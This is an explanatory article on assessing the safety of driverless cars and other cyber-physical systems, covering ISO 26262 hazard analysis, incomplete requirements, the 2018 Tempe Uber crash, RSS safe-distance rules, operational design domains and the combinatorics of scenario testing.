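# Assessing the safety of adaptive cyber-physical systems when requirements cannot cover every situation

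## Cyber-physical systems and how their safety is normally assessed

In a cyber-physical system (CPS), software senses and controls physical processes. According to *cyber-physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, a CPS's behaviour depends on both its computational and its physical parts, so nobody can predict it from the software alone. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give an artificial pancreas as an example of a small, closed CPS and a regional energy grid as an example of a large, interconnected one.

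Cyber-physical systems control things like steering, braking, heating and dosing, so their mistakes can injure people, and somebody has to judge before release whether the danger is acceptable. Engineers have usually done this by writing requirements, which state what the system must do and must avoid under given conditions, and then checking the finished system against them. This works well for a car's brake controller but much less well for a driverless car, in large part because the driverless car has to do work that a human driver used to do.

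In an ordinary car, pressing the brake pedal pushes fluid through the brake lines to the wheels, and the brake controller can alter the pressure along the way. The controller monitors the speed of each wheel. When a wheel is about to lock, the controller repeatedly holds, releases and reapplies the pressure so that the tyre keeps its grip and the driver can still steer. It can also brake a single wheel to stop the car from spinning. The controller uses only a few quantities, such as pedal position, wheel speeds, fluid pressure and the car's rate of turn.

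A driverless car has brakes like these too, but software decides when to use them. The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver's supervision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for such vehicles, divides that task into steering, controlling speed, recognising objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people by lights, horn or gesture, but excludes choosing the destination. An ADS performs this task only within its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, that it was designed for. By 2025, about 8,000 driverless taxis were operating in China and the United States, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted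 for self-driving cars*.

### From hazard analysis to release

Two standards set out the conventional approach. IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems in any industry, such as emergency shutdown equipment and railway signalling, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Both deal with functional safety, which IEC (2022) defines as the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs.

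For example, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), written for the US road safety regulator, applies the early stages of ISO 26262 to a typical brake controller. The analysts first defined the system's boundary, then looked for hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss such as a crash when combined with unfavourable conditions around it. To find them, they took each command the controller can give and asked what would happen if it came too late, lasted too long, was too strong or never came. They found nine hazards, including unrequested braking and braking that is too weak.

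The next step is to assess each hazard's risk, which combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each driving situation on severity of injury (1 to 3), exposure, meaning how common the situation is (1 to 4), and controllability, meaning how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. Losing control of the car's speed while braking hard in heavy traffic scores 3 + 4 + 3, which gives D. An unwanted swerve during a high-speed emergency manoeuvre is as severe and as hard to control, but such manoeuvres are uncommon, so it scores 3 + 2 + 3, which gives B. Becker and colleagues drew up 201 driving situations for this exercise and kept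 the worst rating for each hazard. The ratings still involve judgement. For example, the analysts could not agree on how controllable the situation was for unintended propulsion.

Each hazard then becomes a safety goal, such as preventing insufficient braking under all operating conditions. The study had eight goals, because one covered two similar hazards. The analysts searched the components for anything that could prevent a goal from being met, and found 722 causal factors. For example, if the wheel-speed signal has too low a priority on the car's internal network, the controller receives old data and keeps releasing the brake after the wheel has stopped slipping. From this analysis they derived 198 functional safety requirements.

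According to *ISO 26262*, a glossary entry by the software vendor itemis, engineers then refine the safety goals into detailed requirements for hardware and software, build the parts, and test from the parts back up to the goals. They document the link from every safety goal to a test case. This is mostly verification, which checks a system against its specification, whereas validation checks whether the system does what is needed in the real world. In an example from IEC, a valve is required to open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. An engineer can verify that with a stopwatch and a gauge. Passing that test does not show that two seconds is fast enough to keep the vessel from bursting, which is a question for validation.

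Before release, the manufacturer assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases can be very long. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) mentions a preliminary one for airport surface surveillance that filled 200 pages. If the assessors accept the argument, the system goes into service.

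### The assumption, and the driver who made it workable

All of this depends on the requirements being complete, unambiguous and stable. Verification can show that a system meets the listed requirements, but it does not cover situations missing from the list. The same limit applies to the probabilities used in IEC 61508. Engineers state the probability that a safety function will work "under all the stated conditions", so the figure does not account for conditions that nobody stated.

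IEC counts an omission from the safety requirements as a distinct type of failure, and cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems in plants and machinery. Faulty specification was the primary cause in 44% of them, and changes made after the equipment entered service were the primary cause in another 20%. The sample is small and contains only cases that went wrong, so it cannot be used to estimate how often specifications fail, but it suggests that the specification and later changes are good places to look for the cause when a control system has failed.

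The route worked well enough for brakes partly because their job is narrow. For the command to brake all four wheels, Becker and colleagues needed only two variables, namely whether the driver is braking and what other vehicle systems are requesting. They could list every combination and check whether the command would be dangerous in each.

The analysts also relied on the driver to handle whatever the specification left out. They acknowledged that many conditions could lead someone to brake and that considering them all was impractical. So they assumed a competent driver and reduced the traffic scene to one yes-or-no variable, whether a change in braking is needed. A child near the kerb, a police officer waving cars through and a mattress on the motorway are all recorded only as "yes". The driver is also a factor in the risk ratings, through controllability, and in the plan for failures.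 If the controller has a serious fault, one acceptable response is to switch off all the electronic functions, light a warning lamp and leave the driver with plain hydraulic brakes.

Without a driver, developers have to build a component that answers the yes-or-no question. The brake study doesn't assess such a component, because it also assumed that any braking request from another vehicle system was correct. A brake controller that meets all 198 requirements will reliably carry out the ADS's decision even when that decision is bad.

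The scope of ISO 26262, as given in BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety concept phase*, excludes how well a system performs when nothing is broken. Yet a driverless car can fail to detect a pedestrian while every component works as built. The European Commission classes such cases as "operational safety", which covers missed detections, fog, low sun and foreseeable human error. A newer standard, ISO 21448, deals with the same kind of hazard. No list of requirements can cover every situation in city traffic, because the surroundings keep changing. Even a usable list is hard to produce. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of expert workshops, called the lack of actionable and unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verifying new kinds of autonomous systems.

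### Components that learn and systems that change

The software in a driverless car also differs from a brake controller's in that part of it is learned from examples. Programmers can write a rule for releasing a locked wheel, but nobody has found a satisfactory set of rules for recognising a pedestrian from the pixels of a camera image. Developers therefore use a learned component, usually a neural network, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. They collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, then run a training procedure that adjusts the values little by little until the program's answers match the marks.

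A written requirement may state that the car must detect pedestrians at 50 metres, but the training examples largely determine how the network responds to someone carrying a sheet of plywood. Sivakumar and colleagues write that traditional systems get their safety from the requirements developers specify, whereas learned systems can get it from the examples chosen for the training set. In practice, developers still need written requirements to decide which examples to collect and what score is good enough. A gap in the data does the same damage as a missing requirement, but it is harder to spot because no reviewer can find it by reading a document. Reviewers also cannot trace one of the network's values back to a safety goal, as they can with a line of brake code. Sivakumar and colleagues add that it is difficult to show that a network made a safe decision for the right reasons, because people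 cannot fully explain these networks.

That leaves stability. An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after release, and this happens in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Sometimes the maker changes the system, through software updates or by retraining its networks on new data. Driverless taxis are adaptive in this sense, because the company trains and tests a new version away from the road before sending it to the fleet. EU law accounts for such changes. The European Commission provides for an identifier for the software relevant to a vehicle's approval, which lets authorities tell one version from another.

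Other systems adjust themselves during operation. Petrol engines have done this for decades. The engine computer measures the oxygen in the exhaust and stores a lasting correction to the amount of fuel it injects, which compensates for worn parts. Some automated insulin pumps revise their dosing from the patient's recent insulin use. In both cases the software changes a few numbers within limits that the maker set. Bures, Schmerl and colleagues, in *Software Engineering for Smart Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate this fine-tuning of parameters from changes to a system's structure, and they list as an open problem how to tell an opportunity to adapt from a loss of function. Self-adaptation loops that restructure a safety-critical system are still hard to find outside research. (An antilock brake that eases off on ice is not adaptive in either sense. It applies the same rule to a different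 wheel speed.)

After a system changes, the evidence in its safety case still comes from the earlier version, no matter who made the change. ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to reflect the impact of changes in the safety case, but Sivakumar and colleagues note that doing this by hand is a burden for teams that release often. A system's surroundings can also change while its software stays the same. Topcu and colleagues concluded that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and that it should ideally keep adapting as the context changes.

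Regulators have moved in the same direction. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Japan's representative, who presented the drafts that March, said they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

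The assessment of a driverless car runs roughly as follows, although the tasks overlap and teams return to earlier ones. The developers define the ODD, work out which situations occur inside it, and search for requirements that the first list missed. Since they cannot test every situation, they choose scenarios to run in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads, and use the results to estimate how much they have not yet seen. They also build in checks that detect when the car, during operation, meets something they did not prepare it for. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* gives the scope of ISO guidance on automated driving, which also covers the period after deployment. During that period, the developers reassess the system whenever they change it and use reports from vehicles in service to correct their earlier estimates.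 The company, usually together with a regulator, uses this evidence to decide whether the system is safe enough to start carrying people, and later whether it may continue.

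## Why a list of requirements is never complete

A brake controller has few inputs, so its makers can write a nearly complete list of requirements. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* that nobody can do this for a driverless car. The car works in an open context, meaning that its surroundings keep changing and nobody can describe them completely.

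### Purpose, context and realization

The argument comes from four engineers at Bosch, the car-parts maker. They start with three things that every development team has to describe: the purpose of the system (such as driving on a motorway without a driver), the context in which it must work (German motorways in daytime), and the realization, which is the machine the team builds. They draw these as the corners of a triangle because the description of each depends on the other two. For example, metal structures beside the road matter to a car with radar, while heat radiation matters only if the car has a sensor that heat can disturb. A team therefore cannot finish describing the road before designing the car, because a new sensor changes which facts about the road belong in the description.

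Nobody can fully write down a system's context, properties or purpose. The context contains more possible interactions than anyone could list. The properties of a complex machine depend on how its parts interact, so it may not behave as its designers expect. Much of the purpose consists of expectations that people notice only when something violates them. Poddey and colleagues distinguish the intended purpose, which somebody has stated, from the aimed purpose, which is what people meant.

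The industrial safety book *What Went Wrong?* has a small example of the difference between what designers specify and what they want, in *Chapter 33. Control*. A plant relied on its water supply for firefighting, and the designers fitted an alarm that sounded when the pressure fell. Someone then shut off the supply by mistake. The water trapped in the pipe kept its pressure, so the alarm stayed silent. The alarm was specified to detect low pressure, but the designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

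Poddey and colleagues also imagine an all-knowing observer who could sort every combination of purpose, context and machine into perfectly valid and not. The border between them would be a complete specification, and checking a car against it would be ordinary verification. But nobody can find that border, and it would be too intricate to use if they could. Poddey and colleagues therefore set developers the lower target of building a system that causes no unacceptable loss, and accept that some risk will remain.

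### What goes missing on the way to code

Developers get from an idea to working code in steps. For a car, someone writes down the purpose, someone else turns it into requirements for the whole vehicle, several teams split those into requirements for cameras, prediction and brakes, and programmers write the code. Each step replaces one description with a simpler or more definite one, and the new description matches the old one only under certain assumptions, many of them unstated. Poddey and colleagues call such a step a deduction, and the difference that can arise between the two descriptions the deductive gap. Over several steps, these differences produce the specification gap, which is the difference between the specified behaviour and the behaviour needed.

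Suppose the top-level description assumes that pedestrians cross only at crossings. The team designing the prediction software works from that description alone, which is normal because nobody can keep all of reality in mind at every step. Refining how the software treats people at crossings will never account for people who cross elsewhere, because the description omits them. Somebody has to correct the description and redo the work from there, which wastes much of the validation done since. A programmer may notice the omission because she has seen people cross streets, but the process does not guarantee that anyone will.

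Testing can miss the mistake because testers usually take their idea of the world from the same documents as the designers. They may write a thousand tests with pedestrians at crossings, and the car may pass them all. A team with no test results knows that it lacks evidence, but a team with these results may not realize that anything is missing. Poddey and colleagues call such a result a misleading argument and consider it much worse than missing evidence.

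A system can also differ from its designers' model and still be safe by luck. Because the tests pass, nobody learns that the model is wrong, and a later change in what society tolerates can make the system unacceptable without anyone noticing. Assumption monitors check whether the assumptions behind the safety argument still hold, but Poddey and colleagues conclude that only observing the real world can reveal errors that lie outside both the model and these monitors.

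This reasoning shows that a gap can always exist, but not how large it is. For a shuttle that drives slowly around a fenced site, the gap may be too small to matter.

### Four sources of incompleteness

*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) calls the difference between intended and specified behaviour the "semantic gap". It traces the gap to complicated surroundings and systems, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines. Changes after release are another source. Spacecraft provide clear examples because engineers file a report when one behaves unexpectedly. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) studies these reports from eight projects at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

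Some situations are missing from the requirements because nobody expected them. An unexpected outflow of debris temporarily blinded one spacecraft and made its position hard to work out. The engineers then wrote requirements for coping with similar events.

In other cases, people know the situation well but leave the expected behaviour unstated. Human drivers know not to stop across the exit of a fire station, even when stopping would otherwise be cautious. Burton and McDermid point out that a machine that takes over the decision does not also acquire the driver's understanding of what is at stake.

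Interactions inside the system are harder to foresee, because every part may meet its own requirements. While testing the two Mars rovers that landed in 2004, engineers discovered that one component had to wait for a motor to finish its initial move. Lutz and Mikulski found that most new requirements during testing came from such dependencies between pieces of software or between software and hardware.

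Finally, a list that is adequate at release can become inadequate later. On one spacecraft, a damaged solar array could not deploy correctly, so the engineers had to add a software function to compensate. Roads change too, and a specification written in 2015 would probably have included nothing about rental electric scooters, which soon became common in many cities. Reviewing the original list more carefully would not have helped in either case.

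### Evidence from older systems

The British study of 34 control-system incidents that IEC cites is *Out of control* (2003), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Besides specification (44%) and later changes, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the causes as design and implementation (15%), operation and maintenance (15%), and installation and commissioning (6%). So about two-thirds of the incidents came from faults that were in place before the equipment started work.

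The analysis dates from 1995, and HSE presents the cases as obvious, preventable defects. The study is therefore poor evidence that a complete specification is impossible.

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied the safety-related software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. She traced each error to the human mistake behind it and then to the flaw in the process. Most faults in what the software did arose because developers had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors in that group (not of all 209) involved a missing requirement. Safety-related errors tended to come from inadequate requirements, while other errors more often began in the design phase.

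The problem persisted a decade later. Testing of the Mars rovers produced 463 reports, 218 of them about the flight software. Of those 218, 46 (21%) involved missing or incomplete requirements. Lutz and Mikulski then examined nearly 200 critical reports from seven spacecraft already in flight. Of the 44 about flight software, 11 (25%) involved missing or incomplete requirements. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the flight sample contained only critical problems, and neither can predict the figure for a driverless car. But even expert teams with one chance to get a mission right were still discovering requirements after launch.

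### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

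Uber's software sorted each detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects classed as "other" got no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians got no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.

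The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
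| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Nearly every time the software reclassified the woman, it treated her as a stationary object. When it kept one classification long enough to build up a tracking history, it predicted that she would move along the lane like other traffic, although she was walking across it.

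By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could avoid the woman only by braking harder than Uber allowed the system to. The limit was 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take over. After that second, it would brake up to the limit only if doing so could still prevent the crash. With 0.2 seconds left, braking at the limit could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a video on her phone, started to steer just before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

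The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But people at Uber knew that pedestrians do this. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators said they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained them for it. Because the goals in the software left this situation out, tests based on those goals would have left it out too.

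The missing goal was only part of the problem. The software could sometimes predict a mid-block crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Here the changing classifications, the discarded history and the one-second delay combined. At least the delay had a sensible reason, since false alarms could cause violent braking. A reviewer checking one rule at a time could easily miss how these behaviours interacted inside the system.

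The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators contributed. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. The operator was there to handle whatever the design left out, much like the competent driver the brake analysts assumed, but people do this job badly when the automation rarely fails.

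Afterwards Uber added crossing outside a crosswalk to the software's list of possible pedestrian goals, kept an object's history when its class changed, removed the delay, and allowed hard braking even when it would only make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation with the sensor data from that night, the new software recognised the woman 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The repair matches Poddey and colleagues' account, as the engineers had to revise the list of goals. The simulation covers one crash, which the engineers already understood, so it gives little evidence of how the software would handle the next situation missing from the list.

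### Could a few general rules replace the list?

A rule against hitting people would cover the woman in Tempe without mentioning crosswalks. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) based Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) on rules of this kind. They developed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They distrust lists of test scenarios because developers can fit a car to those scenarios without making it safe in others.

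RSS has five principles, which Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out. A car must not hit the car in front, must not cut in recklessly, must treat right of way as something others give, must be cautious where visibility is poor, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Engineers turn the principles into mathematics. For a car following another in a single lane, the gap must be greater than

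d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

where v is the speed of the car behind and w that of the car in front. The response time is ρ, and a is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during that time. The rear car then brakes comfortably at rate b, while the front car may brake as hard as B. If the formula gives a negative number, any gap above zero is enough.

The formula takes the distance the rear car travels while responding and braking, and subtracts the front car's stopping distance. It assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates until it responds and the front car brakes as hard as it can. Since B is greater than b, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car comes to rest, so checking those two moments is enough to prove that the cars do not collide. With values that Hasuo quotes (ρ = 0.3 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared),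 two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, or 45 mph, need a gap of about 34 metres.

The same formula applies whether the front car brakes for a child, a dog or a mattress, so it replaces an endless list of separate cases. The car can check the condition from current positions and speeds, without predicting the future. The principles also help determine who is to blame after a crash.

The five principles are general only while they remain in ordinary language, however. To formalize them, engineers have to write a separate rule, with its own proof, for each driving scenario, such as following, cutting in or crossing, which again produces a list, although a shorter one.

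The proof also takes the positions and speeds as given. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a car approaching a stop sign. One can prove that the control program never lets the car pass the sign, but the proof starts from the sign's position, which a real car has to work out from camera images. The paper lists two further assumptions behind such proofs: that the designer has a complete model of what every other road user might do, and that the physics is accurate. The physics assumption can fail on ice, where a car may not be able to brake at rate b.

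The difficulty in Tempe was perception. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software estimated that the woman was outside the car's path, so a safe-distance rule using those estimates would not have applied to her. By then, the formula with Hasuo's values would have required a distance of about 57 metres from a stationary obstacle, but the car was about 28 metres from her.

Requirements also have to make assumptions about other people. A car boxed in on all sides can do nothing if its neighbours swerve into it, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replaced the aim of never being in a crash with that of never causing one. Hasuo's proof excludes a front car that stops dead because a comet hits it. Ignoring comets is harmless, but a front car that runs into a parked lorry also stops faster than its brakes would allow. The woman in Tempe was breaking Arizona law by crossing where she did, but few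 people would accept this as a reason for a car not to expect her. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want cars to compensate for "reasonable" mistakes by others, but somebody has to decide which mistakes are reasonable.

Choosing the numbers also takes judgement. If the rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the required gap falls from 34 metres to about 16. If instead its response takes a full second, the gap rises to about 56 metres. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), these values balance safety against usefulness, and the right balance varies with local driving culture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted developers to settle the values with regulators. The wording of the principles can also leave something out. Read literally, the duty to avoid a crash does not require a car to brake when braking would make the crash less severe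 but not prevent it, and Uber's design had the same omission.

General rules therefore improve on a long list of requirements, especially for planning how the car should move. Developers still have to write the requirements on perception and the assumptions about other road users, and find evidence for both.

### Why verification still needs precise requirements

Developers should still write requirements, even though the list will never be complete. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) wrote *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, with members from industry, universities and government. They call precise, consistent and complete requirements a "necessary prerequisite" for verifying an autonomous system, but they also accept that the world contains "unknown unknowns" and that behaviour which is obviously reasonable to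 a person is very difficult to turn into requirements.

One of their examples shows why a broad requirement is not enough. A customer might demand fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. In a sense this is complete, since it covers every accident in those conditions, whatever the cause. But to check it directly, developers would have to run an unverified car for a very long time. Engineers therefore break it down into requirements for sensors, decisions and controls, and each breakdown can introduce one of the gaps Poddey and colleagues describe. Leahy and colleagues want research into how to verify that these breakdowns are correct and complete.

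Their paper covers verification but not validation, so it is compatible with the argument from Bosch. Verifying a car against an incomplete list is still worthwhile, because without a precise requirement nobody can say whether a test has passed. The list itself needs separate evidence. Poddey and colleagues ask developers to write down the assumptions behind every step from idea to code, find evidence for each one, and keep checking them after release.

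## Defining where the system may operate and counting the situations

Developers must first write down where they assume the car will drive. They state this in the operational design domain (ODD), and their later safety claims apply only inside it. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (2020) treats the ODD as a way to limit both the safety case and the verification. Once the domain is fixed, an assessor can list the kinds of situation inside it and estimate how many there are. Even a modest domain contains far more situations than anyone can test, so developers have to leave most of them out and justify the omissions.

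### Writing down the domain

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives the example of a car that may operate on motorways, where the law bans pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. Each of these statements limits one attribute: road type, the presence of pedestrians or speed. A real ODD has more such statements. Shakeri's slides from the same year list some for Mercedes's Drive Pilot, a system that drives on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. It needed at least two lanes, visible lane markings, no tunnels and a maximum speed of 60 km/h.

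ISO 34503 (2023) provides a common classification of attributes, so that companies do not each have to invent their own. Broadly, the attributes describe the scenery (such as road types and junctions), the weather and the moving traffic. In 2020, AVSC, an industry consortium on the safety of automated vehicles, published a guide in which developers first identify the road network, then describe its fixed features, look for constraints on operation within it, and write the ODD description. ASAM, a standards association, proposed a format that both people and software can read, so that test tools can take the limits of a test from the ODD. *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains*, a 2025 mapping study, found that standards and laws now treat the ODD as fundamental, but that few established methods exist for working with it.

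The limits of an operational design domain (ODD) come partly from the law and partly from what the car can do. *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles* works out one limit for an automated lane-keeping system. UN rules let such a system drive at up to 130 km/h, but at that speed it must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead. In a simulator, a camera alone had a range of about 205 metres by day and only 135 metres at night. Adding a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, raised the night range to 193 metres. The paper therefore excludes night driving from the ODD of the car with only a camera. Driving more slowly at night might have been another option, since the range the rules require depends on speed.

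Many more conditions affect a complete car. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists factors found relevant across a variety of autonomous vehicle projects, sorted along four axes: the domain, the objects and events the car must respond to, its manoeuvres, and its handling of faults and limitations. The list has 50 entries, many of which cover several items. It includes glare and slippery roads, but also funeral processions, blue stop signs, bouncing drink cans that the car might mistake for obstacles, and smashed insects on a sensor. People generally expect a human driver to cope with these things. Koopman and Fratrik describe their list as "almost certainly incomplete".

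### The world the car actually meets

A car may also meet conditions outside its ODD, and when that happens depends partly on how the ODD is worded. In Shakeri's example, the plain-language ODD covers motorways that ban pedestrians, but the mathematical version of the same statement requires that no pedestrian is present. If someone climbs out of a broken-down car and walks along the road, the automated car is still inside the plain-language ODD and has to deal with the pedestrian, but it leaves the mathematical ODD as soon as the person appears. This is a small case of the deductive gap that Poddey and colleagues describe, because the more exact description has a different meaning.

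Some boundaries are easy to respect, such as tunnels, because a map shows where they are and the car can hand over or stop before it reaches one. But fog can form around a moving car, so developers need ODD monitoring, in which the car checks during operation whether the stated conditions still hold. According to a passage of ISO 34503 that Shakeri quotes, the system needs this monitoring to decide whether to ask a person to take over or start a minimal risk manoeuvre. That manoeuvre brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as standing at the roadside.

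Drive Pilot prompts its driver to take over in heavy rain, snowstorms and heavy fog, and at construction sites. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it must find a safe place to stop while already in the fog. Developers must therefore also specify and test leaving the ODD as a driving task in its own right. Koopman and Fratrik allow developers to declare a combination of factors outside the ODD, but the car must then detect when it has encountered that combination and limit the danger. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the search for hazards under ISO 21448 also extends beyond the ODD.

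Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing some combinations as too unlikely to matter, because a large fleet will often meet them. Suppose a situation arises once in every million kilometres. Most private drivers would rarely or never meet it, but if each of the roughly 8,000 driverless taxis in service in 2025 drove 200 kilometres a day, the fleet would meet it more than once a day.

### One cut-in, many concrete scenarios

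Assessors organise the situations in an ODD by scenario type. One common type is the cut-in, where a car from the next lane moves in directly ahead. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (2022) uses the term for all possible cut-ins, so testers must choose parameter values to get a specific cut-in they can run.

*Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen* (2019), a German paper on optimising test scenarios, sets out the usual method. The assessor fixes some information, lists the parameters that may vary, and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario then has one value for every parameter. For a cut-in on a straight, dry motorway, the ranges might be:

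- the automated car's speed, from 60 to 130 km/h
- the other car's speed, from 60 to 130 km/h
- the gap between them when the other car crosses the line, from 5 to 100 metres
- the time the other car takes to change lanes, from 2 to 8 seconds

In one concrete scenario, the automated car is travelling at 110 km/h when another car, travelling at 90 km/h, cuts in 20 metres ahead, taking three seconds to change lanes. If neither changes speed, they collide 3.6 seconds after the other car crosses the line. A gap of 60 metres would give the automated car nearly 11 seconds, making the test much easier.

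Speed, distance and time are continuous, so these four ranges contain infinitely many concrete scenarios. The assessor has to choose steps to get a finite number. Steps of 5 km/h, 5 metres and one second give 15 × 15 × 20 × 7 = 31,500 scenarios. A single computer that takes one second per scenario would finish them in under nine hours. Halving every step raises the number to about 426,000 and the time to five days. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since coarser steps require fewer tests but leave more of the range unexamined.

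### Counting the combinations

Four parameters leave out most of what could matter in a cut-in, such as the light, the road surface, the type of vehicle, the traffic behind and dirt on the sensors. With twenty factors and five possible values for each, there are 5^20 combinations, or about 9.5 × 10^13. At one second per test, running them all would take about three million years on one computer, or about 300 years on ten thousand.

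Adding a twenty-first factor with five values multiplies the work by five. More hardware helps little against this growth. Adding six such factors multiplies the work by 15,625, which more than cancels the gain from using 10,000 computers instead of one.

Five values are also few for a continuous quantity. Five speeds spread evenly between 60 and 130 km/h would be more than 17 km/h apart. Ten values for each factor would give 10^20 combinations.

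Events can also unfold in many ways from the same start. After cutting in, the other driver may brake, speed up or swerve back. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that fix only the starting scene from those that also fix the models of behaviour, and only the second kind determines what happens next. If the other driver chose one of five actions every second for ten seconds, each starting situation could lead to nearly ten million (5^10) sequences of actions.

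| What the tests cover | Combinations | Time on 10,000 computers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 factors, five values each | 9.5 × 10^13 | 300 years |
| 21 factors, five values each | 4.8 × 10^14 | 1,500 years |
| 20 factors, ten values each | 10^20 | 320 million years |
| 20 factors, five values each, then ten choices among five actions | 9.3 × 10^20 | 3 billion years |

The numbers for real systems are no smaller. If each of Koopman and Fratrik's 50 entries were a single yes-or-no question, they would give about 10^15 combinations. *Which scenarios need to be tested to ensure automated driving safety*, a presentation by Weber, Frerichs and Eberle from the carmaker Opel, gives about 8 × 10^23 for the cut-in alone. These totals depend too heavily on the chosen factors and steps to be useful as measurements, but all of them are large enough to rule out testing every combination.

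### How many tests are needed, and how many are possible

Comparing the number of scenarios that need testing with the number that can feasibly be simulated is more useful than counting every possible combination. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (Amersbach and Winner, 2019) starts from the distance a car would have to drive to demonstrate its safety statistically, which Weber and colleagues put at about six billion kilometres for a system that drives on German motorways. The paper estimates that the number of scenarios corresponding to the required distance is about ten times larger than the number that can feasibly be simulated.

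This gap is small because the required distance contains only a tiny sample of the possible combinations. For example, if an average scenario covered half a kilometre, six billion kilometres would contain 12 billion scenarios, thousands of times fewer than 5^20. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the conversion relies on an estimate of the average distance per scenario and on conservative assumptions about how much scenarios overlap and how unique driving conditions are. Different assumptions could easily change the result by more than a factor of ten.

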